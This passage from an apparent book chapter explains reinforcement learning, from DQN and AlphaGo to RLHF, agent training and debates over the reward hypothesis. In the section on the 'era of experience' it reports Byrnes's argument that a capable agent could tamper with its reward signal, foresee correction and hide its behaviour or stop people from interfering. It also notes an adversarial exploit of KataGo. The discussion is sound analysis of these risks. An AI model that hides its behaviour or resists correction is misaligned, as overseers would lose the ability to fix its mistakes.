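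DQN had a short horizon because its discount factor was 0.99. In games with several lives, its designers shortened the horizon further by ending the training episode whenever the player lost a life. Points scored after that added nothing to the value of earlier actions, so training penalized losing a life more than the game's rules do.

### Replay and the target network

The proof that Q-learning converges does not cover neural networks. Adjusting a network's weights for one screen also changes its value estimates for other screens, and the estimates can oscillate or grow without limit. DQN used two techniques to make this less likely.

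The first, *experience replay*, stores each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state. DQN kept the records from the last million frames and trained on random samples of 32. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a random sample is more varied than 32 frames in a row. The network can also learn from each record many times. Replay also prevents a feedback loop. If the network prefers moving left, its new experience comes mostly from the left of the screen, and training only on that experience could make it forget the rest. Q-learning suits replay because it can learn from actions that an older policy chose. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching replay off made DQN's performance much worse.

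The second technique keeps the target from shifting with every update. Suppose the network values two successive, very similar screens at 10 each, and the step between them earns a reward of 1. The target for the first screen is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Raising the first screen's value to 10.1 will probably raise the second's to about 10.1 too, which moves the target to 11.0. DQN therefore calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, the *target network*, which stayed fixed for many updates before a newer copy replaced it. In the example, the target stays at 10.9 until that replacement.

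After about 38 days' worth of play on each game, DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning results on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it scored more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires much longer plans. In 2020 DeepMind reported that a later system, Agent57, had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set.

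### AlphaGo and its successors

Unlike the Atari programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo had the rules of its game, so it could work out where each move would lead. The difficulty was the number of possible positions in Go. AlphaGo took the board as the state and a legal move as the action. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, and 0 at every earlier move, without discounting.

AlphaGo used a *policy network*, which gave each legal move a probability, and a *value network*, which estimated the result of the game from the current position. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict moves in human games, then improved it through self-play. The value network learned from the results of self-play games.

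When choosing a move, AlphaGo combined the networks with *tree search*, which looks ahead along selected lines of play. In the simpler form that its successor AlphaGo Zero used, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has had 79 of them, with Q = 0.10 and P = 0.5. Move B has had 19, with Q = 0.05 and P = 0.3. The formula gives 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher average value so far. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the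 program includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its search usually found better moves than its policy network chose alone, so training shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its value estimates towards the games' final results. This is a form of Howard's policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and self-play evaluates it. The board alone was not quite a Markov state, because Go forbids some repeated positions, so the network's input included the last eight positions. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

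| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Fan Hui, European Go champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, after three days' training | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |

Tesauro had worried that a program learning Go from self-play would explore too few positions and learn a terrible strategy. These results show that his worry was mostly, but not entirely, misplaced. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a strong open-source program built on similar methods. The opponent, otherwise a poor player, won over 97 per cent of its games by drawing KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

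MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, could search without being given the rules. One part of its network turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers that serves as the state. A second part predicts the reward and the next state from that state and an action, and a third predicts good moves and the state's value. DeepMind trained all three together to match the rewards that followed, the moves that search preferred and the eventual returns. The learned state could omit scenery that affects no reward, because it did not have to reproduce the picture. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari. Its γ for Atari was 0.997, which gave an effective horizon of about 333 decisions.

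Similar methods later worked in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game in which a proof-checking program takes the place of an opponent. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton concede that such systems succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended ones.

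### Learning the reward from people

Nobody has a scoring rule for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's comparisons to construct one. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to give each step a reward r̂ so that

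P(first clip preferred) = e<sup>R₁</sup> / (e<sup>R₁</sup> + e<sup>R₂</sup>)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. The learning system, meanwhile, maximized the predicted rewards.

Christiano and colleagues inferred a reward from people's choices to specify what a machine should do, whereas Rust had inferred Harold Zurcher's costs from his choices to describe him. Here too, the choices leave the reward partly open. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips a person is predicted to prefer, so comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. The researchers set the average reward to zero. They also added up the rewards in each clip without discounting, which they noted assumes that the person doesn't care when things happen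 within the clip.

The robot learned a backflip from about an hour of one person's time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions. Because the reward model changed as more comparisons came in, Christiano and colleagues chose *policy-gradient* methods, which had worked with changing rewards elsewhere. These methods adjust the policy directly by making actions with better results more likely.

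OpenAI applied the approach to its language model GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. In the last stage, a policy-gradient method called PPO adjusted the language model to maximize

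r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model that had learned by imitation. If β is 0.05 and training triples the probability of an answer, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055. It discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

In 85 per cent of cases, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reward, however, estimates the preferences of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. They judged answers to other people's questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the users wanted.

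### One decision or hundreds

Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a *bandit*, after the slot machine. A bandit problem has one choice per episode, followed by a reward. Here the model receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a score, and then the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such training as a "degenerate" Markov decision process with a horizon of one step.

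A language model produces an answer one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the answer so far as the state. The next state is the old one with the new token added, so the Markov property holds automatically. The score comes with the last token, while each token has its own share of the penalty. With 50,000 possible tokens, a five-token answer can take about 3 × 10²³ forms, far more than the number of positions in backgammon.

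Without discounting, these two descriptions rank policies identically, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the rewards along the chain add up to the score for the whole answer. But they suggest different ways of assigning credit.

Suppose a model starts half of its answers to a mathematics problem by setting out the steps, and 80 per cent of these turn out correct. It starts the other half with a guess, and 30 per cent of these are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.55. A method that treats the answer as one decision gives every token the reward minus this average. A method with a value function can credit the start with the change in expected reward that it caused, and the rest of the answer with what happened afterwards:

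| Start of the answer | Result | Credit for every token, as one decision | Credit for the start, with a value function | Credit for the rest, with a value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Correct | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Steps | Wrong | −0.55 | +0.25 | −0.80 |
| Guess | Correct | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.70 |
| Guess | Wrong | −0.55 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

When a language model's whole answer is treated as one decision, a lucky guess gets as much credit as careful work, just as a bad move got credit in a game that Michie's matchboxes won. The luck averages out over many answers, and answers that start with the steps still become more common. A value function makes learning less noisy, but it needs training, and its estimates may be wrong.

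### Answers a program can check

Some questions do not require a reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run code against tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1-Zero model this way, with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company also used written examples, and reward models for questions without checkable answers.

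DeepSeek's method, GRPO, treats each answer as one decision when assigning credit. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value function. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling each correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The check covers only the final answer, so an answer with faulty reasoning still earns the full reward if it reaches the right number.

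### When the model can use tools

A language model that searches the web or edits files faces a multi-step problem. Its actions can change things outside the conversation, and it receives only partial information about the results. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process. *ProgAgent* (2026) does the same, citing Åström's 1965 paper, and divides the state into an environment component and an interaction component.

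| | One answer | Chain of tokens | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the answer so far | The conversation and the outside systems, which the model observes only in part |
| Action | The whole answer | The next token | A message or a tool call |
| What follows | The episode ends | The new token joins the text | The outside systems may change unpredictably |
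| Reward | One score | One score at the end, less a penalty per token | A check at the end, sometimes with credit for partial progress |

In Åström's treatment, the planner updates a probability for each hidden state. A language model has no such calculation built in and relies instead on the record of the conversation, much as DQN relied on past frames. Zhang and colleagues write the model's choice as depending on the current observation, which is enough only if that observation includes the relevant history. The workshop's manager also needed more than the latest test piece to decide whether to repair the machine.

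Designers also choose how much of the history the model receives. Usually, the raw output of every tool call is added to the text the model must read. *ProgAgent* instead has the model write a program that calls several tools and prints only selected results. This changes what the model observes and can make a step longer, because one action can now contain several tool calls. The length of a step affects how heavily later rewards are discounted. If an agent makes 20 calls and writes 500 tokens for each, a discount factor of 0.99 per call leaves a final reward with 83 per cent of its weight at the first call, while the same factor per token leaves it with practically none.

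Many designers avoid the problem by not discounting. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes a discount factor in its formal definition but trains only on the final reward of each episode. *ProgAgent* uses a program that returns pass or fail at the end. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal in ordinary language and a reward if it completes the task. With such rewards, a successful agent gets the same score whether its route was careful or reckless, unless the check covers side effects.

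A language model can also supply the environment. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, another language model simulates the tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs in which language models provide the policy, the transitions and the reward. An agent trained this way learns how the simulator responds, which may differ from how a real database or customer would respond. All of these are research systems, and companies may train their leading commercial models differently.

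### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people and pleasing human judges cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge. A judge who scores a cake recipe before anyone has baked it may reject one that is better than any they know. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty. They suggest that a single grounded reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, citing an earlier argument they made with others. They also want agents to have "streams" of experience that last months or years, instead of short episodes. For example, a health assistant might track a user's sleep and exercise and give advice that helps only much later.

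Coding agents that learn from running their programs already have a partly grounded reward. Learning from long streams of experience is a bigger step from the methods of the 2026 tool-use papers, which train on episodes that end with a check. A stream may never end, so an agent can't wait to add up the rewards and must learn from estimates of future value. Silver and Sutton expect value functions to matter again, after training on human feedback made them less important.

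Since a general assistant must serve many goals, Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the network would use those reports to adjust the reward. People could then correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious harm, although Silver and Sutton admit that this is not guaranteed. They also accept that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent acts on its own for long periods.

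In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will come from agents like these but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes accepts that engineers fix today's systems in a similar way, by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward or the training. He argues that this stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because it can then hide its behaviour or prevent people from interfering. The disagreement is mainly about whether people could still correct a very capable agent after noticing a mistake.

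Byrnes is less worried about language models trained mainly on human text. They learn to behave like people by imitating them, whereas the agents that Silver and Sutton propose would learn mostly from reward. He expects imitation to offer less protection as language models gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

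## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

Silver and Sutton want a neural network to turn a user's goal, such as better fitness, into a single number for an agent to maximize. The idea that any goal can be turned into such a number is older, and is called the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. Sutton proposed it in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits the wording to Sutton and Michael Littman.

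In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose the different and bolder idea that intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximize reward.

Whether a reward exists that expresses a given goal is a separate question from whether anyone can find that reward, and from whether an agent would become intelligent by maximizing it. Most of the formal results concern the first question, which mathematicians can settle once they have defined the goal.

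### A task that no reward expresses

Any single deterministic policy has a reward that makes it optimal. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one by assigning +1 to the action the policy takes in each state and −1 to any other. Expressing a goal as a reward becomes difficult when several policies are acceptable.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learner through rewards alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they found examples that no *Markov reward* (a reward that depends only on the latest step) can express.

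Suppose a delivery robot goes back and forth between corridors A and B, and can keep left or right in each. Alice doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both, so that people know what to expect. The robot visits the corridors in the same order whatever it does. Its return is therefore one amount that depends on its side in A (a<sub>L</sub> or a<sub>R</sub>) plus another that depends on its side in B (b<sub>L</sub> or b<sub>R</sub>):

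| Side in A | Side in B | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a<sub>L</sub> + b<sub>L</sub> | yes |
| Right | Right | a<sub>R</sub> + b<sub>R</sub> | yes |
| Left | Right | a<sub>L</sub> + b<sub>R</sub> | no |
| Right | Left | a<sub>R</sub> + b<sub>L</sub> | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, v, the other two returns must also add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v, and all four policies are optimal. Alice can't even make both acceptable policies better than the other two, because their returns would then have a larger sum.

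The result doesn't depend on the fixed route. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both best actions in A and in B. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so the mixed policies are optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward determines the set of best actions in each state, and every policy that chooses from these sets is optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

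Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of the corridor example, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. Their theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies, and states that Alice cannot redefine. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so these experiments don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

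Alice can solve this in two ways. She can pick one acceptable policy, such as "always left", and reward it. But if someone later blocks the left side of corridor B, a robot rewarded for keeping left will use the left in A and the right in B, which is what she wanted to avoid. Or she can include in the state which side the robot used last, and give a reward of 1 whenever it uses that side again. This reward expresses her goal exactly, and still works when one side is blocked.

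This increases the number of states, here from two to four. A goal that depended on the last ten left-or-right choices would multiply the number of states by 1,024. Abel and colleagues chose to study Markov rewards partly because rewards that depend on long histories suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

### What a goal must be like

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They defined a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*. A prospect gives a probability to each of several possible histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They showed that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

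| Axiom | In plain words | What giving it up permits |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. | Goals that cannot be compared, as some philosophers say of justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Preferences that go round in a circle, possibly with no best option |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their ranking unchanged. | Limits on averages, and a preference for deciding by a fair lottery |
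| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Absolute priorities, such as refusing any extra risk to life for any profit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. | Goals in which the past changes the ranking of futures, as with the corridor robot |

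Under the first four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns every history a numerical utility u, such that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises u, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

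The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. For a step t followed by either of two futures, A and B, it requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t alone:

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the usual return, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Koopmans had derived a similar form from axioms about consumption that involved no chance. The corridor robot's preferences violate the fifth axiom because a step on the left makes another left step better, while a step on the right makes a left step worse. A discount factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a ranking in this way.

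Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider a series of increasingly strict conditions on preferences. If the past never affects the ranking of futures, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger condition, which they call additivity, sets every multiplier to 1 and leaves the ordinary sum of rewards. If only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not figure skating, the utility of a sequence is the difference between the values of those two states.

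The two-number form also covers the exponential utility that Bellman and Lehman had allowed in the gold mines. With z for the total mined, one example is u(z) = 1 − e<sup>−cz</sup>, which describes an owner who dislikes risk. Mining g units and then z more gives

u(g + z) = (1 − e<sup>−cg</sup>) + e<sup>−cg</sup> u(z)

The first term is a reward, and e<sup>−cg</sup> is a discount on everything later. If c is 0.01, mining 60 units earns a reward of 0.45 and multiplies the value of everything later by 0.55. A scalar reward can therefore accommodate dislike of risk, provided that the discount may depend on how much the owner has just mined.

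### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that many natural tasks cannot be expressed as a scalar Markov reward. These include tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve aversion to risk, and tasks that concern what is possible rather than what happens.

Silver and colleagues reply that several objectives can be combined into one reward by giving each a weight. A robot taxi could earn points for punctuality and lose them for energy use and danger. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) contest this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objecting that Silver and colleagues treat the single reward as the general method and methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases.

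A weighted sum works when the designer knows how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. It can fail when the goal includes a limit. Suppose each day the workshop can close, run slowly, earning 6 and producing 1 unit of waste, or run fast, earning 10 and producing 2 units. The owner wants the highest average profit with average waste of at most 1.5. The best plan is to run fast on half the days, chosen at random, and slowly on the rest, which earns an average profit of 8.

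The designer might turn this into one reward by charging for waste. At a price below 4, running fast every day is best, which breaks the limit. Between 4 and 6, running slowly every day is best, which gives up profit. At exactly 4, a fast day and a slow day are both worth 2, so the right plan is optimal, but so is running fast every day.

Bowling and colleagues reply that goals like this can break the axioms, and the workshop's goal does break independence. The owner prefers a slow day to a fast one because a fast day exceeds the waste limit. But if each option is combined with a 50% chance of closing, the slow one earns 3 on average with 0.5 units of waste, and the fast one earns 5 with 1 unit. The owner then prefers the fast option, which earns more and is now within the limit, although independence requires the preference to stay the same.

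Both sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether such preferences count as goals. Regulators and managers often set limits on averages, so excluding these preferences makes the hypothesis much less general than "all of what we mean by goals". The linear programs of the 1960s could impose such limits directly, so planners did not need to exclude them.

Enlarging the state helps here too. The designer can add the waste produced so far to the state and impose a large penalty for going over budget. An agent with that reward would mix fast and slow days. But the planner must then compute values for every possible amount of waste. The goal also changes slightly, because the penalty enforces a limit on each run, while the owner asked for a limit on the average over all possible runs.

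Designers can also keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out. In the corridors, Alice could count +1 for keeping left in A and −1 for keeping left in B, and require a long-run average of zero. Only the two consistent policies meet that requirement.

An absolute priority needs several numbers for a different reason. In a 1953 report for RAND, Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory by dropping its continuity axiom, which replaces the single utility with a list of utilities compared in order. A planner can then compare two options on safety first and consider profit only if they tie.

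### Risk and the past

The debtor in the gold mines, who needs 60 units, satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. The remedy was to add the gold already mined to the state. That amount can take 61 values (0 through 59, or "60 or more"), so the 10,000 states of the two mines become 610,000.

Other attitudes to risk are harder to express as a reward. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its designer scores policies by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The agent must remember the first reward to follow this better policy, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding the first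 reward to the state solves the problem.

That makes the policy expressible, but not the designer's whole ranking, because a penalty on variance also breaks independence. The goal is also odd, since an agent that has already received a reward of 1 turns down another reward of 1 only so that its total matches what it would have been if the first had been 0. The debtor is a better example of risk sensitivity, because people do have debts and the only drawback in that case is a larger state.

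### What could have happened

Some goals depend on possibilities that never come about. Suppose a manager has one day off to give to either of two equally deserving workers, and thinks tossing a coin is better than choosing either of them outright. This preference breaks independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each.

Bowling and colleagues suggest a further condition that would also rule this out: what counts as good behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that did not happen. The manager could object that the coin toss made the decision fair. The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "the first worker gets the day off after a fair toss" and "the first worker gets it because the manager chose" are different histories. The reward can then be higher for the history with the toss.

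Besides requiring more computation, this reply weakens the hypothesis. If a designer may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, almost any preference can be made to fit. The hypothesis is informative about goals only if there is some restriction on what may go into the state.

A related kind of goal concerns what the agent can do. A designer may want a robot never to enter a room it could not leave, even if it has no reason to leave. In a known building, the designer can penalize the robot for entering any room with no way out. But whether a room has a way out depends on the transition probabilities, so if someone changes a lock, the same reward may no longer match the designer's goal.

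### Finding the number

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in finite environments. A designer lists the acceptable policies, and a linear program either returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists.

One experiment tested the method on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. Alice accepted two policies, both of which avoid any step that could make the agent slip into the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, so even in this simple case the usual reward did not quite express what Alice wanted.

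The method has limited use because a designer who can list every acceptable policy hardly needs a learning agent. The designer must also know the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will act in.

Bowling and colleagues use a different method, building the reward from comparisons between prospects. The method assumes that these comparisons satisfy all five axioms, but experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people's choices often do not. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is fair, but a designer who asks people for comparisons has only their answers to work from.

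A group's preferences may not fit any reward, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three contractors rank answers A, B and C from a language model. From best to worst, one ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce the majority's choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

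Howard's clients at Sears wanted profit, which was easier to write as a reward. Any two sums of money are comparable, and profits from different seasons add up, so the preferences of a risk-neutral firm nearly satisfied the axioms. Profit also didn't have to cover everything the firm cared about, because managers could overrule the recommendation.

Bomber planners had no such accounts, and RAND's analysts disagreed with the Air Force about how to count the lives of the crew. The reward hypothesis extends that problem to every goal. The reward now has to include everything that matters, weighted correctly, because the agent acts on it directly. Bellman doubted that people could make their objectives reasonably precise, and he had claimed much less for his own method.

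### Would maximizing reward be enough?

Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from the reward hypothesis. They accept that a designer can induce almost any behaviour with a reward tailored to it, such as one for each grammatical sentence a machine produces, but they claim that abilities will appear without such tailoring. A squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to handle utensils and persuade children to make less mess. Many different rewards would call for much the same abilities, so the choice of reward might not matter much for intelligence.

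The expressivity theorems therefore don't refute *Reward is enough*. An agent could become intelligent by maximizing a reward for clean kitchens even if no reward expresses the goal of always using the same side of a corridor. A proof that every goal can be written as a reward also wouldn't show that agents can learn to maximize those rewards.

Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for winning and losing but discovered new openings and learned to balance local battles against the whole board. This is good evidence for board games, but they extend the claim to language and social intelligence by analogy with the natural world, where the environment is far richer. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless and criticizes its proponents for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence.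 Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximizing reward cannot explain knowledge, language or imitation.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The hypothesis concerns agents that are good at maximizing reward in rich environments, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered. If an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can always blame the algorithm or the environment. Language models do not settle the matter either. They learned language mostly by imitation, which shows that engineers can produce linguistic ability in another way, but the hypothesis is only that reward is "enough", not that it is necessary.

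## What the model assumes about states, change and the agent's separateness

Even a reward that expresses a goal exactly can lead to bad decisions if the rest of the model is wrong. Three assumptions matter most: the present state contains everything relevant from the past, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent's own workings lie outside the system it acts on. Planners usually had good reasons to accept all three, but a learning agent that acts for itself has weaker reasons to do so.

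### A state that contains enough

In symbols, the Markov assumption is

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

In an ordinary MDP, the agent also observes the state directly. This assumption restricted planners little, because they chose the states themselves. In a 1951 memorandum that Klein quotes, Bellman starts from a problem described at every stage by a set of parameters, and the analyst had to choose those parameters.

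The analyst can choose the states badly. Suppose the workshop's machine always runs well for exactly two periods after a repair and is then worn. An analyst who records only "good" or "worn" will find that half of all good periods end in wear, and arrive at the familiar model with a 0.5 chance of wear. Repairing a worn machine is still the best policy, so the mistake does no harm at first. Then a customer offers 5 for a job that needs a good machine in the next period, with a penalty of 10 if the workshop can't do it. The analyst expects to lose 2.5 on average and refuses. In fact, the workshop would certainly earn 5 if the machine were fresh from repair, and certainly lose 10 if it had already run for a period.

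The standard remedy is to add the missing information to the state, in this case the number of periods since the last repair. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell defines a state variable as a function of the history that is necessary and sufficient, together with new information as it arrives, to compute the costs, constraints and transitions. He concludes that "all properly modeled systems are Markovian". He objects to the common idea that enlarging the state turns a non-Markovian process into a Markovian one, because the smaller description did not meet his definition of a state.

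The remedy can make the state much larger. One of Powell's examples is a battery whose owner buys and sells electricity. The state starts as two numbers, the energy stored and the current price. If the next price depends on the last three prices, the state needs four numbers. If the owner also has to estimate how much each of those prices affects the next one, the state must include the three estimates and a three-by-three table used to update them, for a total of 16 numbers. A rolling forecast adds another number for every future period it covers.

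Taken to the extreme, the remedy makes the complete history the state. This always satisfies the Markov equation, because the complete history leaves nothing out, but it is useless to a learner, because a complete history never recurs. With two actions and two possible signals, there are over a trillion histories after 20 steps, and a learner sees each one at most once. It can't average over repeated visits, and it can't try every action in every state infinitely often, as the proof for Q-learning requires. To learn from repetition, it has to treat some different histories as the same, which means deciding what in the past matters. Powell's word "necessary" rules out the complete history as a state in most problems, but it doesn't specify what the modeller should drop.

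Even when a state is well chosen, engineers seldom measure every variable in it. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published what is now the standard method for estimating a system's hidden state from noisy measurements. In a POMDP, the planner uses the belief state in place of the hidden state. Powell points out that updating the probability of one hidden state takes three sums over all the states, and that solving the problem requires repeating this for every state, action and observation. He adds that small problems can easily have 10,000 states, far too many for the calculation.

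The planner's probabilities are also only as accurate as the model that produces them. Powell imagines a health official who decides how many people to vaccinate against flu. The spread depends on the temperature now and in the two previous periods. The official can't see the true number of infections, so she fits a model to past test results, and she leaves temperature out. Her model may still pass statistical tests. A student who had written a simulator of the epidemic would notice the omission at once, but nobody has that knowledge of a real epidemic.

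Powell therefore makes a second claim, that all models of real problems are possibly non-Markovian. This is compatible with the first because the Markov property belongs to a model, and people can always build a model that has it. But they can't tell from the mathematics whether the model left out something important.

### Probabilities that change

For transition probabilities, stationarity means that at every time t

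pₜ(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a)

Planners could accept the assumption that conditions stay fixed because they rarely needed it to hold for long. When conditions changed, an analyst could collect new records and solve the equations again.

Suppose the workshop's chance of wear is w instead of 0.5. If the workshop never repairs, a good machine is worth 6/(1 − γ(1 − w)) more than a worn one. A repair pays if γ times this advantage is greater than 6, which simplifies to

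w < 2 − 1/γ

At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.89. Above it, a repaired machine wears out too soon to be worth the trouble.

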